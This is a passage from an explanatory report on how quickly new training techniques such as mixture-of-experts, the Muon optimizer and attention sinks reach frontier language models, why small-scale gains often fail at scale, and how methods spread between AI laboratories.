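The experts take up too much memory for one chip, so developers spread them over many. In every expert layer, tokens have to travel to the chips that hold their experts, and the results have to travel back. If the network is slow, expensive chips sit waiting. DeepSeek worked out how fast the network must be for computation to hide this delay. Sending one token to one expert takes 6hd arithmetic operations and moves 3h bytes, where h is the width of the token's vector and d the width of the expert's inner layer. With C for the chip's computing speed and B for the network's bandwidth, the delay can be hidden when

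C / B ≤ 6hd / 3h = 2d.

In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, d is 3,072, so the limit is 6,144 operations per byte. A chip that performs 2,000 trillion operations a second would need a connection of about 326 gigabytes a second. Larger experts lower this requirement because the chip does more computation for each byte sent.

The overlap requires suitable software as well as a fast enough network. DeepSeek wrote software that splits the experts into waves, so that some are computing while the tokens for others are still on their way. In general use, it ran 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as good software without the overlap.

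Routing also has to be balanced. Early in training, a router may select a few experts more often than the rest. Those experts then get more training and improve, so the router selects them even more, while the others learn little and their chips sit idle. For years, developers usually added a penalty for uneven use, but this can interfere with training the model to predict text. DeepSeek now mainly adjusts each expert's chance of selection during training and keeps only a slight penalty. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses a third method, which sets the allocation directly from the distribution of the router's scores (Kimi, 2026).

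Training stability is still a problem for sparse models, nine years after the first large ones. DeepSeek had been building them for more than two years when it trained DeepSeek-V4, and the loss still sometimes jumped suddenly. The researchers traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers and found that routing seemed to make those values worse. Going back to an earlier saved state helped only for a while. They found two remedies that worked, without fully understanding why.

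Finally, a mixture-of-experts model is awkward to run. Each token uses a small share of the parameters, but all the parameters must stay in memory because the next token may need different ones. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 routed experts per token, and Kimi recommends running it on tightly connected groups of at least 64 accelerators (GPUs or similar chips). A developer with few users or small clusters may reasonably prefer a dense model, even when it knows that a mixture-of-experts model would save computation.

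### Muon, a fast case

Adam was the default optimizer for about a decade, according to Graphcore Research's *How to Scale Second-Order Optimization*. Researchers proposed many replacements, but almost none displaced it. One reason to doubt a new optimizer is that its inventors may not have tuned Adam well before comparing the two.

Muon came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss on a collection of web text as fast as possible, using eight H100 GPUs. The first record listed in *modded-nanogpt*, the project that hosts the contest, was 45 minutes in May 2024. Better settings reduced the time to 31.4 minutes in June. On 4 October, Keller Jordan and Jeremy Bernstein introduced Muon and reached 24.9 minutes, and an improved version took 22.3 minutes a week later. An unfair comparison with a poorly tuned Adam doesn't last long in this contest, because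 anyone who can tune Adam well enough to beat Muon can put it back and claim the record. Muon stayed in all of the next dozen record runs, which were set by several different people.

Adam adjusts every parameter separately. Muon looks at a whole matrix of parameters at once. At each training step t it first adds the new gradient G, which gives the direction that would reduce the loss, to a fading sum of earlier gradients:

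M_t = μ · M_(t−1) + G_t.

Any such matrix can be written as M = U S Vᵀ, where U and V describe a set of independent directions and S lists how strongly the update pushes in each one. Typically a few directions dominate. Muon replaces every strength in S with about 1, so that the weaker directions also get a real update. Computing U, S and V exactly would be too slow, so Muon first scales the matrix down and then repeats a short formula a few times:

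M → aM + b(MMᵀ)M + c(MMᵀ)²M.

Each repetition turns a strength s into a·s + b·s³ + c·s⁵ without changing the directions. DeepSeek's last two repetitions use a = 2, b = −1.5 and c = 0.5, which turn a strength of 0.5 into 0.83 and then 0.999.

The speedrun model had 124 million parameters, and in late 2024 nobody knew whether Muon would still help in a model thousands of times larger or run well on a large cluster. With Adam, developers can divide the parameters evenly among GPUs, because each parameter's update depends only on its own history. Muon works on whole matrices, so it needs the gradients of an entire layer in one place, which requires extra communication. NVIDIA responded with software that gives each GPU whole layers to update. DeepSeek instead wrote an algorithm that packs matrices of different sizes onto groups of GPUs so that each carries about the same load. The padding this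 requires typically adds less than 10% to memory use.

Moonshot did much of the work of scaling up Muon. In February 2025 its researchers used it to train a 16-billion-parameter model on 5.7 trillion tokens. They added weight decay and rescaled the updates so that developers could keep the settings they had already tuned for Adam. In larger runs, attention scores could grow out of control and disrupt training. Moonshot fixed this with QK-clip, which limits the weights that produce those scores. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports training a trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in loss. Moonshot released the model in July 2025, nine months after Muon's first speedrun record. It was about 8,000 times the size of the model used in the speedrun.

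DeepSeek later used Muon for most of DeepSeek-V4, but kept a version of Adam for some parts, such as the layers that turn tokens into vectors and back. The model didn't need QK-clip because its attention design already keeps attention scores from growing too large. Kimi K3 uses a refined version of Muon that treats each attention head separately, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the same refinement beat ordinary Muon in DeepSeek's own tests.

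Companies adopted Muon quickly partly because they had to change little else. An optimizer is used only during training, so a company that switches to Muon can run the finished model on the same chips and software as before. Mixture-of-experts, by contrast, required new training software, new serving software and, in practice, better networks. Muon also had unusually good evidence for a method tested only on small models, and anyone with eight GPUs could check it.

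Muon's lag also depends on which work counts as the first description. Researchers proposed evening out updates in this way as early as 2015, but their calculations were slower and their results were mixed. Measured from then, the idea took a decade to reach leading models, and only its final form was adopted quickly.

The contest also shows that a survey of papers alone would miss some techniques or date them too late. Muon first appeared as code and a social media post. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, many of the improvements that later cut the record from about 3 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds had not been published outside the contest's code.

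### Companies that adopt their own methods

In several rows of the table, the same company invented the technique and released the model that used it, as DeepSeek did with GRPO and Moonshot did with Kimi Delta Attention. The recorded lag in these rows leaves out any work the company did before publishing. For example, the lag is zero for DeepSeek's sparse attention method, which the company introduced in September 2025 together with the first model that used it.

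Moonshot's researchers introduced Kimi Delta Attention in *Kimi Linear* and used it nine months later in Kimi K3, alongside some layers of another kind (SemiAnalysis, *Kimi K3*, 2026). The method is a recent form of linear attention, a family of designs whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than with its square. For each new token, the model looks up what its fixed-size memory holds under the token's key, compares that with the new value, and writes in only the difference. Old information gradually fades. In an earlier design, Gated DeltaNet, each attention head has a single rate of fading, while Kimi Delta Attention gives each row of the memory its own rate. The researchers reported that a model combining the new layers with ordinary attention outperformed one using only ordinary attention, on both short and long texts.

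Adoption by an unrelated developer is better evidence that a technique has spread. That took 13 months from publication, until *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) used the method in November 2026. Before adopting it, the developer compared it with Gated DeltaNet in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. The method lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points. The 13 months therefore include a second round of testing that Moonshot did not need.

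Companies don't always use their own inventions quickly, though. Google described both mixture-of-experts and SwiGLU and was also the first to put them into a leading model, but this took 59 months for mixture-of-experts and 26 for SwiGLU. Meta used grouped-query attention, another Google technique, in Llama 2 after only two months.

### Epoch AI's count of adopted innovations

The only systematic evidence covers the period before June 2023. Cottier and colleagues checked ten large models for 26 innovations that companies had helped develop, to find out which companies contributed most. Google's 14 innovations accounted for 55 adoptions, OpenAI's 5 for 19, and Meta's 3 for 13. On average, each company's innovations appeared in about four of the ten models, so even successful techniques were missing from most of them. Some of the techniques are alternatives to each other, though. For instance,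 the list includes four ways of marking word order, and a model needs only one.

The researchers asked readers to treat these results with particular caution. They called their choice of innovations, origins and models somewhat arbitrary, and some papers left it unclear whether a model used a technique. They also counted a model as using a post-training innovation if the same company had applied it to a later variant of that model. They left out GPT-4, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 for lack of information, so the count excludes the most capable models of early 2023.

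The biggest limitation for measuring lags is that the list includes only innovations that appeared in at least one of the ten models. This rule made sense for the researchers, who were dividing up credit for techniques that mattered. But a list of only successes can't show what share of new techniques reaches large models, or whether that share has changed.

### What gpt-oss reveals about a closed developer

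In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models under the name gpt-oss, its first open language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The release gave outsiders a rare look at how a closed developer builds a model.

Most of the architecture was familiar. According to OpenAI's model card, both models use mixture-of-experts, rotary position embeddings, grouped-query attention and a variant of SwiGLU. Half of their attention layers cover only the last 128 tokens, in an arrangement similar to GPT-3's. OpenAI trained the models with FlashAttention and used YaRN, a method outside researchers published in 2023, to extend the length of text they can handle.

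The models also have a version of attention sinks, which outside researchers had described in September 2023. An attention head normally has to divide 100% of its attention among the earlier tokens, even when none of them is relevant. OpenAI added a learned number z′ to the calculation, so that the share of attention going to token j becomes

exp(z_j) / (Σ exp(z_k) + exp(z′)),

where z_j is that token's score and the sum covers all the tokens the head can see. If a head sees two tokens with scores of 0, each would normally receive 50%. With z′ = 2, each receives about 11%, and the remaining 79% goes nowhere. DeepSeek later used the same trick in DeepSeek-V4 and cites both the 2023 paper and OpenAI's release.

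So at least one leading closed developer uses many published methods, including some from universities and rival companies. The dates give only upper limits on how long OpenAI took to adopt them. Grouped-query attention was 27 months old when gpt-oss came out, and attention sinks were 23 months old, but OpenAI may have adopted both much earlier in models it has never described.

It's also hard to know how closely gpt-oss resembles OpenAI's best models, because the company has a reason to keep its most valuable methods out of a model that anyone can inspect. The card explains much less about data and training than about architecture, and says only that post-training used reinforcement learning methods similar to those behind o3, one of OpenAI's closed reasoning models. If OpenAI's main advantages are in data or training, the release would not reveal them.

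### Has the lag become shorter?

The table appears to show a large fall in the lag. The median is 19.5 months for the four techniques first described between 2017 and 2021, and 8.5 months for the eight described from 2022 onwards.

Much of that difference comes from the choice of techniques and models. Some older techniques also reached leading models quickly. The decoder-only Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, appeared in January 2018, and OpenAI used it in the first GPT model that June. Pre-normalization was described in a paper in September 2018 and used in GPT-2 in February 2019. The scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues came out in January 2020 and guided GPT-3 four months later. Cottier and colleagues list all three as innovations, and adding them to the older group cuts its median delay to 12 months.

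The recent figures could just as reasonably be higher, because Llama 2, Mixtral and DeepSeek-V2 were strong open-weight models but well behind GPT-4. If only models closer to the frontier count, grouped-query attention and direct preference optimization first appear in Llama 3.1 405B, each after 14 months, and GRPO first appears in DeepSeek-V3, after 10 months. With those changes, and with attention sinks added at 23 months, the median for the recent group is 10 months. The gap between the two periods then shrinks from 11 months to 2, and the samples are too small to support a trend either way.

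Comparing the older models with the newer ones is also partly a comparison between companies. The older models are from Google and OpenAI, while the newer ones are mostly from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which publish more and may also be more willing to try new methods.

More developers can shorten the lag even if none of them gets faster, because the lag is measured to the first leading model that uses a technique. Suppose each developer adopts a technique after a delay that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 48 months, independently of the others. With n developers, the average wait for the first adoption is 48 / (n + 1) months, which is 24 months with one developer, 12 with three and 6 with seven. The shorter wait matters for forecasts of the best available system, but each developer's own average delay is still 24 months.

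### Slow adoptions that nobody can see yet

Even a perfect list of adopted techniques would have another bias that makes recent delays look shorter, because the slow adoptions of recent techniques haven't happened yet. A technique published in 2017 could take five years to be adopted and still appear in the table, while one published in January 2025 can appear only if someone has already adopted it.

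Suppose that lags never change, that every technique is eventually adopted, and that lags are always spread evenly between 0 and 4 years. The true average is 2 years for techniques of any date. Someone who collects the data at the end of December 2026 would nevertheless find the following:

| Technique published | Longest lag visible | Share adopted so far | Average lag among those |
|---|---|---|---|
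| January 2023 | 4 years | 100% | 24 months |
| January 2024 | 3 years | 75% | 18 months |
| January 2025 | 2 years | 50% | 12 months |
| January 2026 | 1 year | 25% | 6 months |

The average seems to fall by half a year every year, although nothing has changed. This effect is large enough to produce the whole fall in the real table, from 19.5 months to 8.5. It can't be the full explanation, because there have been about three years or more for slow adoption of the 2022 and 2023 techniques to show up. But those techniques are in the table because they became well known, and methods that spread quickly tend to become well known. Attention sinks, which are from the same period, took almost two years and are easy to overlook.

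A fairer test would give every technique the same amount of time to be adopted. For each year, a researcher would list the techniques published that year and count how many appeared in a leading model within 12 months. A technique that took 30 months would miss the cutoff whether it was published in 2018 or 2024, so the extra time older techniques have had to show long lags would no longer skew the comparison.

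The list must also include techniques that no leading model ever used. Suppose researchers publish 100 techniques a year and developers eventually adopt 20 of them, with lags spread evenly over four years. Five of each year's 100 would be adopted within 12 months, and the test would correctly show no change. If adoption became twice as fast, so that the 20 lags were spread over two years, the number would rise to 10. A list of only adopted techniques would make the share adopted within 12 months look too high for recent years, because some of the 20 would not have been adopted yet and would be missing from the total.

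The researcher would need a rule for choosing the papers on such a list without considering what happened later. The list could include every paper from a given year that claims to improve the training of a language model with at least a billion parameters. Because the number of companies is growing, the researcher would also have to keep the set of developers constant, or at least report results for each one separately. The number of papers also rises each year, so the share adopted could fall even while developers take up more techniques than before. The researcher should therefore publish the counts along with the percentages.

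No count of this kind seems to exist for language models. The list from Cottier and colleagues could be a starting point for the older years, but someone would have to add the failures. The test for 2025 can't be finished before the end of December 2026, when the last techniques from 2025 will have had their 12 months.

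## Why do many improvements found in small experiments never reach the largest models?

Nobody seems to have counted the techniques that worked in small models and then failed in large ones, and companies rarely publish their failures. But some developers have described how they test new methods, and researchers have compared methods at several model sizes. This evidence suggests several common reasons for failure.

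### From a small run to a full one

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes how the company tested changes for a model that has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. The company used a "scaling ladder," a series of models of increasing size that share one design.

They first train the current recipe, the baseline, at several sizes. The amount of data stays at a fixed number of tokens per active parameter (a parameter the model uses for a given token). They then fit a curve to the results:

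L = A / C^α + E

C is the compute used in a training run, A and α are constants, and L and E are again the loss and its lower limit.

Next, they train a small model with the candidate change. If it reaches loss L′ using compute C′, the curve gives the compute the baseline would need to reach the same loss. Dividing that amount by C′ gives the efficiency gain, which is a compute-equivalent gain calculated from a fitted curve. A gain of 1.3 means the baseline would need 30% more compute.

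The developers repeat the test on larger models to see how the gain changes. Suppose a change has a gain of 1.3 at 10^20 operations, 1.2 at 10^21 and 1.1 at 10^22. It has beaten the baseline every time, but if the trend continues, the gain will fall to 1.0 at 10^23, which is no improvement. A change with a steady gain of 1.1 would be better for a large model.

The company adds changes that pass to the baseline, as Hugging Face does, and then decides which recipe to risk in a full training run. Microsoft AI's main run used 30 trillion tokens and 8,192 GPUs.

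### Weak baselines

A poorly tuned baseline can make a new method look better than it is. This often happens with optimizers, because their results depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten newer optimizers with AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, or even faster. The researchers tuned every optimizer the same way, varying one setting at a time, keeping any value that clearly lowered the loss, and repeating the process until no change helped. After this tuning, none was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW.

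Part of the explanation is that several papers copied their learning rate from GPT-3's recipe. For a model with 100 million parameters, a better learning rate makes AdamW, the baseline optimizer, up to twice as fast. *The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) reports a speedup of nearly 2× from using different learning rates for different parts of the model. Wen and colleagues list it among the papers that used the GPT-3 recipe, so the size of the claimed speedup is doubtful. They didn't test its method, which may still help.

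Comparing two optimizers at the same settings is also unfair, because they may need different ones. The Lion optimizer works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1.

In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) tested a variant of Muon that weakens weight decay as the learning rate falls. With identical settings, the variant was 1.52 times as efficient as ordinary Muon, but after Xin tuned both, it was only 1.03 times as efficient. The remaining advantage seems real, since the variant won all four repetitions with different random seeds, but a company might reasonably decide that 3% isn't worth the trouble.

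### Gains that change with size

The result of a fair comparison at one model size may still not hold at another. In Wen and colleagues' tests, Muon's speedup over AdamW fell from about 1.4× at 100 million parameters to 1.1× at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, Muon no longer improved average benchmark scores. The researchers predicted from fitted curves that it would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

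Companies have nevertheless used Muon in much larger models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Microsoft AI trained the model described in its June 2026 report with AdamW but, according to Xin, used Muon for the 2.8-trillion-parameter MAI-Base-2. These decisions suggest that the prediction was too pessimistic, although they don't show how much Muon helped.

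The settings are one possible source of error. Wen and colleagues used a formula to predict the best settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models instead of searching for them again. They checked the formula for AdamW with a full search at that size, but don't report a similar check for Muon. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) cites other work in which an optimizer's advantage disappeared because researchers had scaled its settings incorrectly.

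Poor tuning can reverse the apparent trend. Xin trained models with 1.9 million to 15 million active parameters and measured their errors in bits per byte of text. With identical settings, the variant's advantage over ordinary Muon shrank from 0.035 to 0.024 as the models grew. With both methods tuned, the advantage rose from 0.0036 to 0.0051. A developer relying on the first comparison would have concluded that the variant helps less as models grow. The second trend is uncertain because Xin ran each setting only once at the two larger sizes and some of the best settings fell outside the range tested.

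Which method works best can also change with the amount of training data. In Wen and colleagues' study, Muon was the best optimizer when models trained on one to four times the amount of data that Chinchilla scaling recommends, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times that amount. Developers often train well beyond the recommended amount because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Microsoft AI typically uses 500 to 1,000 tokens per active parameter in its main runs, but only 100 to 200 in most architecture tests.

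Microsoft AI also reports a small-model result that reversed in a large model. In an earlier generation, its researchers compared two data mixtures, one with about 50% code and the other with much more science and mathematics. In small models, the science-heavy mixture did better on a test of scientific and technical text. The company then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture for about 20 trillion tokens, changing nothing else. The science-heavy model led at first, but the code-heavy one overtook it about halfway through training, even on the scientific test.

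The researchers suspected that the reversal came from two sources of good but repetitive scientific text, which made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other. They hypothesized that a small model benefits from such text throughout training, while a large one learns what it contains and then gains little from seeing it again. Whatever the cause, the reversal shows that a small test can pick the wrong data.

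### Changes that interfere with each other

Developers adopt a whole recipe, and improvements that work separately may overlap, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations.

In Microsoft AI's tests of mixture-of-experts models, the benefit of a shared expert, a subnetwork that processes every token, depended on how the model's layers were arranged. Adding one to a model with experts in every layer raised the efficiency gain from 0.94 to 1.03, an improvement of about 10%. It had little or no benefit in the company's preferred layout, which alternates expert layers with ordinary ones. The ordinary layers may already provide the same benefit, since they also process every token.

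Other changes cause problems that are easy to miss in a small model. At the start of training, a Transformer's attention layers spread attention almost evenly over the earlier tokens. This makes the tokens' vectors more alike, so the router in a mixture-of-experts layer sends too many tokens to the same experts. Microsoft AI found that the imbalance gets worse in deeper layers. In its illustration, the busiest expert received about four times the average number of tokens. Setting the attention layers' output to zero at the start of training reduced this to about 1.6 times.

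Muon also needed fixes before it worked well in large models. Besides Moonshot's fixes, *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) lists a variant that reduces communication between chips. When a promising method fails in a large run, developers often can't tell whether the method is bad or only needs a similar fix. Finding out takes more large runs, and developers may prefer to spend the computation on another idea.

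### Training time and serving costs

A method can reduce the number of operations needed for training and still make training slower. Microsoft AI tested a design with a shared expert and experts in every layer against its own layout. The design was 1.03 times as efficient when the company counted operations, but 0.82 times as efficient when it counted training time on its own chips, and the company kept its layout.

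Measuring time gives established methods an advantage, though, because engineers have spent years making them run fast. In most tests, Microsoft AI counts operations instead, so that it can judge what a new method might achieve after similar engineering work.

The benefit of a new optimizer can depend on how it is implemented. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared the Muon optimizer with AdamW on small language and image models. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons with equal amounts of data. On the language models, however, AdamW was ahead after equal training time, because the standard Muon code took up more than half of that time. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work that reduced the overhead of such optimizers to less than 10%. A small laboratory using standard code could therefore reject a method that a company with more engineers would find worthwhile.

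Some improvements pass every test of quality but still don't reach the final model. Microsoft AI's models became more efficient as the number of experts rose from 256 to 1,024, but the company chose 512 to limit the cost of training and running the model. Tokenizers it trained itself, which split text into tokens, also improved performance somewhat, but it used an existing OpenAI tokenizer because that was easier to combine with its other tools.

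### What happened to the speedrun's improvements

The NanoGPT speedrun, the contest where Muon first appeared, has an unusually complete record of improvements to a small model. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) analyzes how much computation these improvements saved.

The contest's fixed target, a loss of 3.28 for a model with about 124 million parameters, lets researchers measure efficiency directly. Gundlach used AI tools to estimate the number of operations in each record run. Operations fell almost as fast as training time, and software improvements that left the operation count unchanged contributed only about 1.1×. The gains therefore came mostly from reducing computation rather than using the chips better.

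Gundlach estimated that efficiency improved by about 1.6× a year between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 30× in total. This excludes gains from better data, because the contest holds data fixed. The yearly rate depends on counting from 2019, a date chosen because the contest's starting recipe resembles GPT-2. Counting from 2024, when the contest began, would give a much higher rate.

The improvements gave similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly larger in the smaller model. The contest also has a track for models of about 350 million parameters, where most of the progress came from applying changes already found in the smaller model. Many of the tricks therefore still work when the model is at least 12 times larger. But a trillion-parameter model is hundreds of times larger than the 1.5-billion-parameter one, and Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has warned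 that some of the tricks are unlikely to scale.

Some improvements may be scale-specific, meaning they work only near one model size. A possible example is a learning-rate schedule that suits a very short run of a small model. A scale-dependent gain, such as the Transformer's, instead grows or shrinks steadily with computation. The contest is poor at finding changes whose benefits grow with scale, because contestants have no reason to keep a change that helps only larger models.

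Gundlach also compared the speedrun with the earlier experiments on the origins of algorithmic progress. For 2019 to 2023, those experiments imply a gain of 2.85×, while the speedrun's yearly rate implies 6.77×. He thinks part of the difference comes from tricks that don't work in larger models or that suit only this contest, and that the earlier experiments probably missed some real innovations.

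### The cost of inventing a method

If small experiments often mislead, perhaps only large companies can invent useful methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) investigated how much computation successful inventions had required. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, listed 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models on which they were based.

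For each innovation, he estimated the computation used to train every model in the original paper and added up the results. He also estimated the total speed of the hardware. The Transformer paper, for example, used one machine with eight GPUs.

| Innovation | Year | Operations in the experiments | Hardware speed (trillion operations a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 |
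| AdamW | 2017 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 329 |
| SwiGLU | 2020 | 5.6 × 10^20 | 1,440 |
| PTD-P, which splits a model across thousands of GPUs | 2021 | Negligible | 479,232 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 2,200 |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | No estimate |

Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations. Many perform the same calculations more efficiently, so their inventors didn't have to train a whole model to check whether it would learn as well. Some still needed a very large cluster for a short time, as PTD-P did.

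Among the other innovations, the number of operations grew by about 2.5× a year (95% interval: 1.9× to 3.4×). Hardware speed grew by about 2.1× a year. Cheaper chips can't explain the whole increase, because computation per dollar rose by only about 1.3× a year.

Barnett used these figures to study compute caps, legal limits on the computation a developer may use. A cap equal to GPT-2's training computation would have ruled out about half the innovations, and so would a limit of eight H100 GPUs. He concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls on chips were unlikely to slow it much in rival countries. If the trends continue until 2028, however, a typical innovation will need about 1,000 H100s, and the median innovation that requires substantial training will need 10^24 operations. Much looser caps could then have an effect.

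These estimates cover only the original papers' experiments on successful methods, so they leave out failed ideas and most of the later testing in larger models. That testing can use more compute than inventing the method did. For example, fill-in-the-middle, one of the innovations in the catalogue, trains a model to supply text missing from the middle of a document. The original experiments used about 6.6 × 10^22 operations, and DeepSeek later used 8.6 × 10^22 to check the method.

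A strict cap might therefore leave researchers with many ideas but little ability to test which ones work at scale. But Barnett notes that researchers with less computation would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. The historical figures measure how much computation inventors used, which may be more than they needed.

### Why experiments use most of the computation

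Final training runs account for a small part of a leading company's research spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final runs of released models. The rest paid for scaling experiments, basic research, synthetic data and other work, and would include any large model that OpenAI trained but never released. These shares are uncertain, because Epoch AI combined press reports of OpenAI's total spending with its own estimates of training costs. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final runs, according to Epoch AI.

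The computation needed to test an idea on a scaling ladder rises quickly with model size. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, doubling the parameters also doubles the data, so the run needs about four times as much computation. The four smallest models in Microsoft AI's ladder have 365 million, 760 million, 1.5 billion and 2.6 billion active parameters, and the largest of them uses about 70% of the computation needed to train all four. A single run at a later step on the ladder, with 21.7 billion active parameters, would take about as much computation as testing 48 ideas on the four small models.

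Companies can try many ideas in small models but can afford to test only a few in large ones. Suppose a company can afford ten large tests a year. If its researchers find 20 promising changes instead of ten, the company still tests only ten, and the others have to wait. By the time their turn comes, the baseline has changed and the small tests may need repeating.

Small improvements are also hard to justify in a costly run. If a full run costs $100 million, a new method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient saves about $9 million when it works. But if the method has a one-in-ten chance of ruining the run, the expected loss is $10 million, more than the expected saving of about $8 million. More tests could cut the risk to one in a hundred and make the method worth about $8 million on average, but they would pay off in that run only if they cost less than that.

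Epoch AI suggests that companies with the largest training runs may stick to proven methods because a failure costs them more. The cost of computation alone doesn't explain this caution, since a successful new method also saves more in a larger run. A failed run can also delay a company by months, and a company that makes only one such run a year can't count on its successes to balance its failures.

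### Can small tests predict more?

Part of the problem comes from bad experiments, which researchers can improve. Better predictions could let developers skip some of the large tests. Wen and colleagues fitted a formula for AdamW's settings using only models with up to about 500 million parameters. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the predicted settings produced a loss within 0.003 of the best result from a full search. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found almost the same ranking of optimizers at 124 million and 210 million parameters, although that is a small increase in size.

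Microsoft AI changed its process after the data mixture that won in small models lost in a larger one. It paid more attention to how each mixture's results changed with scale and limited how often training could repeat any source. When it retested the best mixtures with about 2.8 times as much computation as the original tests, the same mixture ranked first. This is encouraging, but the full run used far more computation than the retest.

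Other predictions have worked less well. Xin used the best settings from two model sizes to predict those for a third, which had about four times as many active parameters as the second. The predicted values were 1.3 to 1.5 times the best ones. Using them would have increased the error by up to 0.002 bits per byte, which is large because the two methods differed by only about 0.005.

Small experiments can also differ from large ones in ways unrelated to model size. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* ranked some improved versions of Adam above Muon. Wen and colleagues found the opposite, and attribute the disagreement largely to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. The first paper's most carefully tuned experiments used at most 100,000 tokens per batch, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Microsoft AI's main run used 134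 million tokens per batch.

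## How quickly does one laboratory's advance reach the others?

Outsiders can seldom see when one laboratory learns a method that another has developed. They can measure the catch-up lag, which is the time until a rival's model is equally capable. Most of the available measurements compare open-weight models with the best closed ones. Recent estimates of that lag range from about 3 to 10 months, and they differ on whether it is shrinking.

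### How methods travel between companies

The simplest route is a published paper. Meta used Google's grouped-query attention two months after Google described it, and gpt-oss uses many methods that other groups published.

This route may be narrowing, but the evidence is limited. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that AI companies are withholding key information, though transparency covers much more than training methods. The newest figures come from a July 2026 preprint co-authored by John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies scientific practice, and covered in a news report that Roughly Daily reproduces in *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations*. Ioannidis's team counted the papers and preprints on which a researcher from any of 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion, was first or last author. More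 than half of the companies had none, and the 317 companies together produced about one in a thousand of the AI papers published in 2025.

Those numbers show that AI start-ups publish little, but not that they publish less than they used to. The count excludes Google and Meta, because they aren't private companies, as well as blog posts and technical reports, where companies like Moonshot and DeepSeek describe their methods. The preprint found that Chinese companies consistently published more than American ones. So rivals can still read a good deal about how to build a strong model, though less about how to build the best ones.

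Researchers also take what they know with them when they change jobs. Epoch AI mentions moves from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI, as well as moves towards the richest companies. Pay is one reason, as junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Universities lose researchers to companies too. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites an estimate that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than those ten years in with average citations. Nobody seems to have measured how many months a rival saves by hiring someone who has already made a method work.

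When a company releases a model, its rivals learn that its capabilities are achievable, even if the company publishes nothing about how it built the model. Epoch AI compares this effect to the four-minute mile. Other laboratories put more effort into a problem once they know it has a solution, and they can look for clues in any details the first company disclosed. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

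A laboratory that releases a model's weights shares more, because anyone can then inspect the architecture and continue training from the saved parameters. The weights don't reveal the training data or failed experiments, though. Anyone who can use a model, open or closed, can also collect its answers and train on them.

### GPT-3, a published idea that spread slowly

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. The main lesson was that a familiar design, made much larger and trained with far more computation, could do many tasks nobody had trained it for. This was easy to understand, but researchers elsewhere couldn't get the weights of a comparable model until May 2022, when Meta shared OPT-175B.

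Several companies had built comparable models by then, including DeepMind with Gopher and Google with PaLM. Most of them got there by continuing their own research on larger models, not by trying to copy GPT-3.

The biggest obstacle was getting enough computation, and the next was finding people who could keep such a large training run working. OpenAI hadn't released the software it used to train GPT-3, but NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, a public code base for training large models across many GPUs, could do much of the same job. It was used in training OPT-175B and several other models. Groups without their own clusters needed sponsors. The cloud company CoreWeave gave free computing to EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, for a 20-billion-parameter model, and French research agencies provided €3 million worth of computing for the BLOOM model.

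Building OPT-175B took Meta 78 days, including 33 days of training, once it had the chips, staff and software. Most of the two years passed before the project started.

Knowing that GPT-3 worked probably sped up work at some companies. GPT-3 arrived about 11 months (range 5 to 17) earlier than earlier growth in training computation and one researcher's expectations would suggest. The best guess is that it brought forward work on larger models at Google and DeepMind by six months (range 1 to 18). This second range is wide because DeepMind was already scaling up its models when GPT-3 appeared, and it's hard to say how fast it would have done so otherwise.

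### Reasoning models, a hidden method that spread quickly

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to work through problems, and that the model did better when it spent longer on them. OpenAI didn't publish the details of the training method.

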